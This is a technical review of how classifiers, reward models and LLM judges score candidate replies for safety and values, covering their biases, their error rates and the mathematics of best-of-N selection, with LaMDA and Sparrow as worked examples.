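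Encoders take little computation to run, but they are inflexible. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023), in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, point out that a safety filter's training data must include examples of every behaviour it is supposed to catch. They also used one classifier that scores a reply together with the conversation and another, the toxicity detector PerspectiveAPI, that scores the reply alone. The conversation matters for a reply such as "Yes, I think so too", which is harmless by itself but not as an answer to a racist remark.

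A rule-conditioned classifier reads the rule along with the text, as the Moral Stories encoder did with norms and the classifier in DeepMind's Sparrow did with its rules. *LPG* (2026) notes that such classifiers need no retraining when the policy changes. But working out which clauses apply can be slow, and in its tests the classifiers that wrote out their reasoning took more than ten times as long. Rules also interact. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests classifiers on 1,000 conversations with rules that include exceptions, which excuse a violation, and conditions, which create one. A rule against deception might exempt surprise parties, and a classifier that overlooked the exemption would mark down a good reply.

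Reward models usually learn without a definition of the value, so anything that sways the annotators' choices can affect the score. This makes them easy to train for general quality, but it is hard to call their scores a measure of one particular value.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared five LLM judges and several ways of reducing their biases. The best configuration agreed with human preferences 71% of the time and cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which followed a scoring rubric, wrote out its reasoning and judged each pair of replies in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method agreed 69.5% of the time and cost about 1.5 cents per comparison.

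Comparing every pair among 16 candidates takes 120 comparisons, which cost between 12 cents and $1.80 per prompt at these rates. A knockout tournament needs only 15. Scoring each reply separately takes 16 calls and prevents the order of the replies from affecting the result, but the judge can't compare two close candidates directly.

### What sways LLM judges

The best-known problem is sensitivity to the order of the replies, and recent evidence on it seems contradictory. Soumik found almost no effect of order in any of the five judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles in both orders, and reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

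Soumik's position test used two identical replies and let the judge declare a tie, which is about as easy as such a test can be. Zarei and colleagues set a harder test, using different summaries of similar quality and requiring the judge to pick a winner. They suggest that the order of the summaries determines the choice when a judge can't find a difference in quality. When they allowed ties and had the judge assess each criterion separately, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44–65%. A best-of-N program often has to pick a winner from similar replies too, particularly when post-training has made the candidates nearly identical.

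Length also affects the result. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a clear winner, but only 57% after the researchers made all summaries about equally long. Judges differed more in Soumik's tests, where Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favoured padded replies, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version.

Formatting had the largest effect that Soumik measured. Four of the five judges strongly preferred text with markdown, such as headings and bullet points, to plain prose with the same content. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose markdown 73–97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Markdown is probably a poor fit for some kinds of writing, such as a personal apology.

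*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews earlier evidence that judges also respond to a text's sentiment and favour their own outputs over those of other models. This preference should matter little if all the candidates come from one base model, but it could give the judge's own outputs an advantage in a pool drawn from several models.

### What sways reward models

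Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for biases in four reward models and three LLM judges. They had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39% of all pairs, and on more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. Their judgments were closest to people's on lists. They also chose flattering replies about as often as people did, which was about half the time, while the LLM judges chose them about 75–85% of the time.

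Some of this comes from the training data. In a sample of the comparisons used to train the reward models, when only one of two replies used a list, annotators chose that reply 65.5% of the time. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, acknowledges that some users may not read both replies carefully and may judge by length, tone or formatting. A reward model can then exaggerate a mild human tendency. Across the five features in the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the reward models' preference.

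Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated reply is labeled as the worse one. Average disagreement fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Other biases affect some groups of people more than others. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on prompts and replies in White Mainstream English and on versions machine-translated into African American Language. Every model was less accurate at picking the better reply in the translated versions, by four percentage points on average. One model correctly scored a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN higher when the question was in mainstream English, but scored the reply that gave the PIN higher when the question read "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

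All 17 models also gave the translated replies lower scores on average. The evidence from texts people wrote in both dialects is weaker, since only six models scored the mainstream version higher. Rule-based translation can sound unnatural, which may explain part of the difference. But the researchers had to score the human-written texts without a prompt, so that test is imperfect too.

Words for groups of people can also lower a score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Two of the models gave very low scores to words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", probably because these words appear disproportionately often in the unsafe replies that annotators rejected. If the same thing happens in longer texts, a reranker could pass over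 a kind and accurate reply because it mentions the group the user asked about.

### Values from before preference training

Developers build a reward model by further training an existing language model on comparisons. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked whether the choice of original model affects the values reflected in the reward model's scores. They used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency, such as "success" and "freedom", and with communion, such as "love" and "family". Ten leading reward models scored these words as answers to 54 versions of the greatest-thing question, half of which asked about the worst thing instead.

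Reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured agency more than those built on Google's Gemma, which leaned toward communion. The Llama models also ranked words for authority and fairness higher as answers to the positive questions, while the Gemma models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In an earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, one scored "Freedom" highest and the other scored "Love" highest.

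To find the cause, the team trained its own reward models from both starting points with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A gap remained even in other researchers' models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though those models used a different training method.

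One-word answers are very different from full replies, so the size of the effect on reranking is unknown. Its direction still matters to anyone selecting for values. Two reward models with similar benchmark results may rank different replies highest when the question is whether to move away from one's parents for a better job, and the preference data may not explain the difference.

### How well systems detect Schwartz's values

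Detecting specific values in text is harder than choosing the better of two replies, and systems that do it score low. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested both encoders and prompted language models on about 14,600 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. About half of the sentences express none of the 19 values the systems looked for. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages F1 over the values, so humility, which is far rarer, counts as much as societal security.

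The best encoder scored 0.314 with only 184 million parameters. The prompted language models had up to 123 billion parameters, and the best of them scored 0.241. The comparison favours the encoder because it was trained on similar sentences, while the language models were given no examples. The language models also date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

Giving the models the whole document raised the encoders' scores by 0.025 to 0.038 but lowered the language models' scores. Adding two short notes from a collection of definitions and distinctions raised every model's score by 0.013 to 0.030. The smaller encoder gained almost as much from random notes, but for the one language model the researchers checked, only notes relevant to the sentence helped reliably. A developer who prompts an LLM judge to score for a value should therefore choose the definitions in the prompt carefully.

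Low scores partly reflect disagreement among people. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans who had completed training and passed a short test rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of the 19 values. The team then measured how similarly two raters of the same post ranked the values, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

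| Compared with one person's ratings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without examples | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on high-agreement posts | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to that person's answers on 25 other questions | 0.334 |

The measure is strict because most ratings are zero and a small change can reorder many values. The comparison between the rows matters most. The fine-tuned model predicted a person's ratings better than another person did, but it still predicted them poorly.

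Reported scores are much higher when each text has just one main value. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) asked language models to name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, choosing from Schwartz's original ten. Twenty models were right 68% of the time on average, and the best, Gemma-4-26B, was right 86% of the time. Two human annotators chose the same value as each other for only 62% of the texts. However, the reference answers came from two other language models, and the researchers had kept only texts on which those two agreed, so the results don't show that the best model is better than people.

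The models labelled 29.5% of the texts about universalism (concern for all people) as benevolence (concern for those close to us), but made the opposite mistake only 2.9% of the time. One model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. A program that used that model to select for benevolence would also reward demands for equal rights, and averaging repeated runs wouldn't help because the mistakes are systematic.

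Results for moral foundations are more encouraging. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) compared language models with annotators on more than 100,000 texts and allowed for uncertainty in the human labels. The models did about as well as the best annotators overall. They missed fewer moral foundations but found slightly more that weren't there.

### Whose judgement a majority label represents

Most classifiers learn from one label per text, so developers must merge the annotators' answers, often by majority vote. This works well if the disagreement is random noise, but Epstein and colleagues argue that much of it isn't. Their annotators all agreed that one post, which said that not every disability is visible, expressed concern for others and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about humility. Some reasonably read the post as a reminder not to assume too much about other people, while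 others saw little humility in it.

Suppose 60% of people would see humility in a post. A majority vote among five random annotators would come out "yes" about 68% of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the label. With 500 annotators, the vote would almost always be "yes". That would remove the noise, but the classifier would learn to treat the post's humility as a fact, even though 40% of people reject that reading.

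The labels therefore depend partly on who the annotators are. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Republicans were also more likely than others to see humility. A majority label represents what most of these American participants saw, and a different group might have produced a different label.

*Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) found that annotators agreed less on authority, loyalty and purity than on care and fairness, which people across the political spectrum tend to endorse. Modelling annotators individually helped most for authority and purity. A single majority label therefore loses more information about the values on which political groups differ.

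Developers can get more consistent labels by using experts. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), people judged whether 150 passages used moral language to support a demand or position, and those who knew the project well agreed with each other most. Some of the disagreement among newcomers was probably about the definition rather than morality, and better training can reduce that part. But a few experts who share an interpretation represent fewer people than a crowd does, and their agreement doesn't show that a chatbot's users would agree.

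## How classifier errors limit what selection can achieve

Even if everyone agrees which replies to a prompt are harmless, a classifier will reject some harmless replies and accept some harmful ones. The effect of these errors on best-of-N depends heavily on the prompt, and drawing more candidates cannot remove it.

### A classifier that accepts or rejects

In the simplest version, the classifier gives each of the N candidates a yes or a no. The program returns one of the accepted candidates at random, or nothing if there are none. Iyengar derives the exact probability that this returns a good reply. Let $p$ be the share of good replies among the base model's outputs for this prompt, $\tau$ the true positive rate and $f$ the false positive rate. A single draw is both good and accepted with probability $a$, and accepted at all with probability $s$:

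$$a = \tau p, \qquad s = a + f(1-p)$$

All N draws fail to win acceptance with probability $(1-s)^N$. If the classifier accepts a candidate, that candidate is good with probability $a/s$, which is the classifier's precision on this prompt. The draws are independent, so it doesn't matter how many others the classifier accepted or which one the program picks. The probability of success is therefore

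$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

As N grows, the bracket approaches 1 and success approaches $a/s$. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling.

Suppose we apply a classifier with $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ to 1,000 replies to an ordinary prompt and 1,000 replies to a hard one, such as a harmful request with a clever pretext.

| | Ordinary prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies | 950 | 50 |
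| Harmless replies accepted | 855 | 45 |
| Harmful replies accepted | 5 | 95 |
| Precision ceiling | 99.4% | 32% |

The classifier judges 90% of the replies correctly in both columns. On the ordinary prompt, so few replies are harmful that the classifier accepts only a handful of harmful ones. On the hard prompt, it wrongly accepts a tenth of the harmful replies, which is about twice the number of harmless replies it accepts.

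Acceptance multiplies the odds that a reply is good by $\tau/f$, which is 9 here. On the ordinary prompt, the odds go from 19 to 1 up to 171 to 1. On the hard prompt, they go from 1 to 19 up to 9 to 19, so an accepted reply is still more likely to be bad than good. On a test set that is half harmless and half harmful, the classifier's precision would be 90%, which is much higher than its precision on the prompts where selection matters most.

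Extra draws help on the hard prompt only at first. Success is 4.5% with one draw, 15% with four, 29% with 16 and 32% with 64. With 64 draws, coverage (the chance that the pool contains a harmless reply) is 96%. A trial with only a few draws would barely reveal the problem. A classifier that never accepted a harmful reply, but was otherwise identical, would succeed 17% of the time instead of 15% with four draws, and 95% instead of 32% with 64.

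False positives do far more harm than false negatives. The program can usually make up for a wrongly rejected reply by drawing again, but it can't tell a wrongly accepted reply from a rightly accepted one. If the classifier accepted every harmless reply, the ceiling on the hard prompt would rise only from 32% to 34%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 49%. Reaching 95% with $\tau$ at 0.9 would take a false positive rate of about 0.25%, one-fortieth of the assumed rate.

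A separate check can reduce false acceptances. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had small language models write and run code to check the calculations in candidate solutions, discarded those that failed, and used a reward model to rank the rest. They prove in a simplified setting that rejecting wrong outputs more reliably always makes best-of-N more successful. Such a tool could catch false claims in a reply but is unlikely to catch unkind ones.

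The error rates may also vary by prompt. Iyengar found that a language model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones. Yu et al. (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied searches that prune partial solutions and found that their verifiers misranked candidates more on difficult and unfamiliar problems. If a value classifier also misranks responses more on hard prompts, 32% is too optimistic for the hard prompt.

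### When returning nothing is better

The formula counts an empty result as a failure, so filtering a single attempt with a classifier can look worse than using no classifier. When Iyengar filtered one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, the share of issues resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1% because the filter rejected some correct patches and there were no other attempts to use instead. But a chatbot that sends no reply, or passes the conversation to a person, may do much less damage than one that sends a harmful reply.

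Suppose a good reply earns one point, a bad one loses a point, and silence earns nothing. On the ordinary prompt, an accepted reply is worth 0.99 points on average, so more draws are always better. On the hard prompt, it is worth −0.36, so the best number of draws is zero. If half of the prompts are ordinary and half are hard, two draws are best. The average is 0.40 points with one draw, 0.44 with two, and 0.43 with three, and it falls toward 0.32 as N grows. After two draws, the program has answered nearly all the ordinary prompts, so further draws mostly turn silence into bad replies on the hard ones.

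Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They sampled solutions until one passed the benchmark's unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, and then checked its correctness with a much more thorough set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of four Llama and Code Llama models, even when computation was not counted against the result. As in the mixture above, this was because the models solved easy tasks within a few attempts, and solutions that passed later were more likely to be wrong. The decline was much slower for some models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

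They also found that weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. However many attempts they made, several models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because even their passing solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's unchecked ones. The incorrect solutions that passed were also worse in other ways, such as how well they followed naming conventions.

Iyengar seems to report the opposite, a false positive rate that rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. But the two rates are defined differently. Stroebl and colleagues count the share of passing solutions that are wrong, while Iyengar counts the share of wrong solutions that pass, which is $f$. Both results can be true. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, 15% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong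 model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass, only 3% of its passing programs are wrong, because it writes so few wrong programs.

Something similar happens with scores. Iyengar applied 19 reward models to answers from two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH. For 16 of the 19, a fixed threshold let through more of the larger model's wrong answers than of the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when he set a separate threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. A developer who upgrades the base model therefore needs to measure the classifier again, because the old threshold may be too lenient.

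### Choosing the highest score

Ordinary best-of-N returns only the candidate with the highest score, so most accepted candidates are never returned. As N grows, the returned candidate's score gets closer to the top of the score range. Iyengar proves that the success rate then approaches the classifier's precision at the top of that range, which is the share of good replies among those with the highest scores.

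Average accuracy is a poor guide to this share. For example, two classifiers might sort the same 1,000 replies to the hard prompt into three score bands. Both accept the top and middle bands, so both have $\tau = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$.

| Score band | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 harmless, 5 harmful | 5 harmless, 20 harmful |
| Middle | 25 harmless, 90 harmful | 40 harmless, 75 harmful |
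| Rejected | 5 harmless, 855 harmful | 5 harmless, 855 harmful |

Classifier 2 might give its highest scores to long safety warnings, which some harmful replies also contain. If the program picks at random among the candidates in the highest occupied band, the chance of a harmless reply is as follows.

| N | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 16% | 15% |
| 16 | 39% | 27% |
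| 64 | 68% | 23% |
| Limit | 80% | 20% |

A developer who tested only four draws would see no meaningful difference between the two classifiers. At 64 draws, Classifier 1 is well above the 32% ceiling for a random accepted reply, while Classifier 2 is below it and getting worse as draws increase.

A scorer can do better than LLM judges on one benchmark and worse on another. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when LLM judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA, the same method was right only about 43% of the time, worse than asking a single judge once.

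### Ties and saturated scores

An LLM judge that scores replies from 0 to 10 has only 11 possible scores, and it may give 10 to half the pool. The program then chooses at random among those replies, so its success rate is the share of them that actually express the target value. A larger pool mostly adds more replies that score 10, which does little to raise that share.

Classifier probabilities can saturate in the same way. Logits of 6 and 9 correspond to probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.9999. Both become 1.00 when rounded to two decimals, but ranking by the logit still separates them.

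The usual way to break ties between a judge's scores is to ask it several times and average. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, averaged five scores per answer, which turns 11 possible values into 51. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scales, repeated evaluation and separate scores for separate criteria all improved best-of-N selection for agents on long tasks. But breaking ties helps only if the finer differences are related to quality. If the judge scores two equally honest replies differently because of their length, the program's choice between them becomes biased instead of random.

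### What the ROC curve predicts

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's $\tau$ against its $f$ at every possible threshold. At the strictest threshold, the classifier accepts nothing, so both are 0. As the threshold falls, both rise until the classifier accepts everything and both are 1. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random good reply scores higher than a random bad one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

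Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given prompt, the success of best-of-N depends only on $p$ and this curve. Write $\tau(f)$ for the true positive rate at the threshold where the false positive rate is $f$, and $s(f) = p\,\tau(f) + (1-p)f$ for the share of all replies that score above that threshold. Then

$$P_N = 1 - N(1-p)\int_0^1 \big(1-s(f)\big)^{N-1}\,df$$

The subtracted term is the probability that a bad reply wins. Any of the $N$ candidates could be that reply, it is bad with probability $1-p$, and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. The integral averages over where its score falls in the distribution of bad replies' scores.

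Different parts of the curve matter at different values of N. Going from one draw to two raises success by $2p(1-p)(\text{AUC}-\tfrac12)$, so only the total area counts. For very large N, only the start of the curve counts. If its slope there is $\lambda$, success tends to

$$\frac{\lambda p}{\lambda p + 1 - p}$$

which is the precision ceiling with $\lambda$ in place of $\tau/f$. The two imaginary classifiers have almost the same AUC, 0.92 and 0.90. But the slope at the start is 76 for Classifier 1 and 4.75 for Classifier 2, and these give the limits of 80% and 20%.

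Results at small N therefore can't be trusted to predict results at large N. Dorner and colleagues show that, whatever success rates a developer observes up to some N, other scorers could match them almost exactly and still end up anywhere from zero to 100% as N grows. If the curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases as $f$ grows, success cannot fall with N. Classifier 2's curve gets steeper after the top band, which is why its success peaks and then declines.

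To test the formula, the team sampled 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and had Qwen and Llama models score them. Simulated best-of-N results closely matched the formula's predictions. On one question, several scorers performed almost identically with up to three draws but differed with more. Across the whole GSM8K test set, a 4-billion-parameter scorer likewise did as well as a 32-billion-parameter one when the pool was small but fell behind as it grew.

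Dorner and colleagues also compare best-of-N with drawing replies until one clears a threshold. When the curve is concave and both methods average the same number of draws, the threshold method is at least as accurate as best-of-N, and both reach the same limit. But the threshold controls the number of draws only indirectly.

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) reach the same ceiling by a different route in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. They study how close selection can come to an ideal method when outputs may move only so far from the base model. They call this limit coverage. It is roughly how many times more probable the selected replies may become than they were under the base model, and is unrelated to the chance that the pool contains a good candidate. On the hard prompt, the classifier accepts 14% of the pool, so keeping only accepted replies makes each of them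 about seven times more probable.

While the limit is tight, loosening it widens the gap, because the ideal method gains more than the real one. In a middle range the gap can shrink, provided the classifier accepts no more replies than are truly good. On the hard prompt it accepts 14% when only 5% are good, so this doesn't happen. Beyond that range the gap stays constant at

$$(1-p)\Big(1-\frac{p}{s}\,(\tau - f)\Big)$$

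For the hard prompt this is 68%, which is 100% minus the 32% ceiling. The quantity $\tau - f$, known as Youden's index, is 0.8 for both prompts in the worked example, which again shows that a single figure for the classifier is not enough to predict how well it will select.

### Comparing candidates for the same prompt

Researchers often calculate AUC by pooling replies to many prompts, which can badly overstate how useful a scorer is for reranking. Suppose a classifier ignores the reply and scores only the prompt, high for ordinary prompts and low for hard ones. With equal numbers of the two prompts from the worked example, its pooled AUC would be 0.95. But it would give every candidate for a prompt the same score, so best-of-N would choose at random.

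A milder version of this appears in Iyengar's data on software patches, where the AUC was 0.79 across all tasks but 0.75 among patches for the same task. The gap arose because the scorer tended to give higher scores on tasks that the agent solved more often. *UniScale* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.81 for a verifier, calculated over 105,840 pooled answers to 210 questions. Some of that may also come from telling easy questions from hard ones. Value classifiers that read the conversation along with the reply could easily make the same error, since a suspicious prompt is a good clue that the reply will be harmful but doesn't help decide which reply is best.

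A scorer can also learn to compare candidates directly. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained one that takes in the base model's internal activations for all the solutions to a problem at once. On problems from the AMC 12, an American school mathematics competition, it picked a correct answer from 64 solutions 58.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the best scorer that judged each solution alone. A version with the same design, trained on single solutions, brought no improvement, so the gain came from using the whole pool. However, part of the information in the pool is how many solutions agree, which would help less with honesty.

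### When more votes make things worse

Taking a majority vote among several unreliable judges works very well if their errors are independent. With three judges that each have a true positive rate of $\tau = 0.9$ and a false positive rate of $f = 0.1$, the majority vote has a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 2.8%, which would raise the ceiling on the hard prompt from 32% to 65%.

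Errors are rarely independent, because the reply that misleads one judge tends to mislead the next. Iyengar models this by giving each candidate its own probability of acceptance, the same for every vote. A majority vote pushes that probability toward 1 if it is above one half and toward 0 if it is below. A bad reply that most judges like therefore becomes more likely to pass. With $\tau_k$ and $f_k$ as the rates after a majority of $k$ votes, extra votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

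$$\frac{f_k}{f_1} > \frac{\tau_k}{\tau_1}$$

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct. Judges always accept nine in ten of these and always reject the rest, so voting changes nothing. But 60% of the wrong answers each appeal to three judges in four. With enough votes all of these pass, and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

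Iyengar checked the condition using verdicts from eight LLM judges. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one vote to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers by 5.2% and of correct answers by only 2.6%. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though overall success barely changed. On GPQA, nine votes cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of correct answers by 7%, and success with 64 candidates improved by 4.8 points. A planner that applied the judges' average error rates to every question predicted about twice that gain.

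A panel of judges for moral questions could easily resemble the one on MATH-500. If the judges all favor a confident tone or a neatly formatted list, a dishonest reply with those features will tend to win the vote. Adding judges with different weaknesses should help more than adding votes from similar ones.

### From maths and code to moral labels

Nearly all of these measurements come from mathematics, science questions and programming, where an answer key or thorough tests determine which candidates are good. Stroebl and colleagues describe their theory as domain-agnostic, and its arithmetic holds for any yes-or-no label, including "harmless" or "honest". But the numbers do not apply to such labels, and none of these studies measured a moral classifier's error rates among candidates for the same prompt.

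Labels for moral qualities are also less certain than an answer key. A ceiling of 99% means 99% correct answers when there is an answer key, but with majority labels it means 99% agreement with the majority, and a sizeable minority may still judge the replies differently. Moral qualities also come in degrees, so someone must decide how honest a reply has to be to count as good, and changing that standard changes $p$, $\tau$ and $f$ together.

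The assumption of independent draws is also less reliable. Iyengar notes that the formula does not account for near-duplicate candidates. Post-training makes these more common, and if the classifier wrongly accepts one near-duplicate, it will probably accept the others. Then the ceiling may not change, but the program needs many more draws to approach it.

A developer can still measure the most important quantity, but not with an ordinary test set. At a false positive rate of 0.25%, the classifier would accept only one in 400 harmful replies, so a reliable estimate would take thousands of labels. The developer needs fewer labels if they sample many replies to each hard prompt and have people label only the top-scoring ones, which are the ones users would receive.

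## Scoring against several rules or a person's own values

A classifier trained to measure one property, such as honesty, doesn't measure others, such as kindness or usefulness, so it can give a high score to a reply that is honest but cruel. A developer who wants several properties needs a score for each and a rule for choosing a reply based on those scores. Different rules can lead to different replies, even with the same candidates and scores.

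### Four rules, four winners

Suppose a user asks whether their short story is ready to send to a magazine, and it isn't. The program draws five candidate replies, and two classifiers score them for honesty and kindness.

| Candidate | What the reply does | Honesty | Kindness | Sum | Product | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Praises the story and says to send it | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
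| B | Praises the effort and hints at another draft | 0.55 | 0.85 | 1.40 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| C | Names one strength and two problems | 0.74 | 0.72 | 1.46 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| D | Says it isn't ready and why, then adds a line of encouragement | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| E | Lists the faults and stops | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The program can discard every candidate below a threshold on one property and rank the rest by another. If it requires an honesty score of at least 0.5 and then ranks by kindness, it drops A and returns B. With a threshold of 0.6 it returns C, and with 0.8 it returns D. Honesty above the threshold doesn't affect the ranking, so at 0.5 D gains nothing from being far more honest than B, which passes by only 0.05. This method suits a property that a reply must have enough of, but where more adds little value.

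A weighted sum, $\sum_k w_k s_k$, gives credit for every increase in a score. If honesty carries less than 18% of the total weight, the flattering lie wins because its kindness makes up for its dishonesty. B wins between 18% and 41%, C between 41% and 48%, and D above 48%, which includes equal weights. Weights mean little unless the scores share a scale. A reward model whose scores run from −5 to 10 would outweigh a probability between 0 and 1. Even on a shared scale, the property that varies more within the pool has more influence. If every candidate scored between 0.90 and 0.95 for honesty, kindness would usually decide the winner.

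Multiplying the scores favours C, which is fairly good on both counts. A score near zero on either property brings the product close to zero, so the lie ranks low even if it is kind. If the two scores were accurate probabilities and the properties were independent, the product would be the chance that a reply had both. However, errors near zero have a large effect, and a classifier that wrongly gives an honest reply 0.01 practically removes it from the pool.

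The last column assumes that this user has asked for blunt criticism, which the program represents as a target of 0.9 for honesty and 0.2 for kindness. It then returns the candidate whose scores $s_k$ are closest to the targets $t_k$:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_k (s_k - t_k)^2}$$

E wins. The other three rules could not have chosen it with any positive weights or thresholds, because D is both more honest and kinder than E. Only a target can penalize extra kindness.

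### LaMDA's filter and weighted sum

Google's LaMDA chatbot combined a threshold with a weighted sum. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe one model that both wrote the replies and scored them. After it had written a candidate, the program appended the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and read off the probability of each rating. This took only a few extra tokens, since the model had already processed the conversation and the reply. The program then dropped candidates whose predicted safety was below a threshold and ranked the others by

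$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The score includes the second and third terms because sensible replies can be very dull. A simple program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness. The team gave sensibleness three times the weight of the others because that worked well across its measures.

The labels gave sensibleness further influence. If crowd workers found that a reply didn't make sense, it automatically counted as neither specific nor interesting. If the model's predictions follow the same pattern, a reply with a 50% chance of making sense should score at most 2.5. A bland reply with probabilities of 0.95 for sensible, 0.10 for specific and 0.05 for interesting would score higher, at 3.0, and a lively reply with 0.80, 0.80 and 0.50 would score 3.7.

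Safety served only as a threshold. Crowd workers checked about 48,000 conversational turns against objectives that Google had derived from its AI principles. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of three workers saw no violation.

LaMDA was clearly safer and better at conversation than the same model without these additions. But the team had also used its classifiers to pick 800,000 good turns out of 2.5 million and fine-tuned the model on them, so the improvement reflects both training and selection. Making the model larger did little for safety by itself. Even with both additions, LaMDA was well below the crowd workers on safety.

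### Sparrow's written rules

DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot from September 2022, used rule-following to rank candidate responses rather than to filter them. Amelia Glaese and colleagues wrote 23 rules for it, such as staying on topic, avoiding stereotypes and not pretending to be human. Sparrow could also search the web and show the user a passage supporting its answer.

*Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, an article about the research, describes two kinds of data that annotators contributed. They picked the best of several replies at each turn of a conversation, and they tried to get Sparrow to break a rule. DeepMind used the choices to train a preference model and the violations to train a classifier that could check a reply against each written rule. Both were fine-tuned copies of Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter language model that Sparrow was also based on. Asking about one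 rule at a time gave the team more specific judgements than a general question about harmfulness would have.

To answer, the program drew eight candidates and returned the one with the highest combined score:

$$S = P \cdot \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{n} r_k\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $P$ is a term that rises with the preference model's score, $r_k$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $k$, and $n$ is the number of rules. The part in brackets, with its exponent, is the geometric mean of the rule scores. Taking logarithms shows how much each part counts:

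$$\log S = \log P + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log r_k$$

Each rule has $1/n$ of the weight of the preference term, so a single violation counts for less as the list gets longer. Suppose one reply has $P = 0.6$ but almost certainly breaks a rule, scoring 0.1 on that rule and 1 on the rest. A second reply has $P = 0.5$ and scores 1 on every rule, so its total is 0.50. The first reply's total is 0.28 with three rules but 0.54 with 23, so with the longer list it ranks above the second.

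A plain product would give the offending reply 0.06 no matter how many rules there were. But it would add up the random errors of 23 classifier scores at full weight, and those errors could easily outweigh the preference term. A developer can avoid both problems by setting thresholds for the few most serious rules and averaging the rest.

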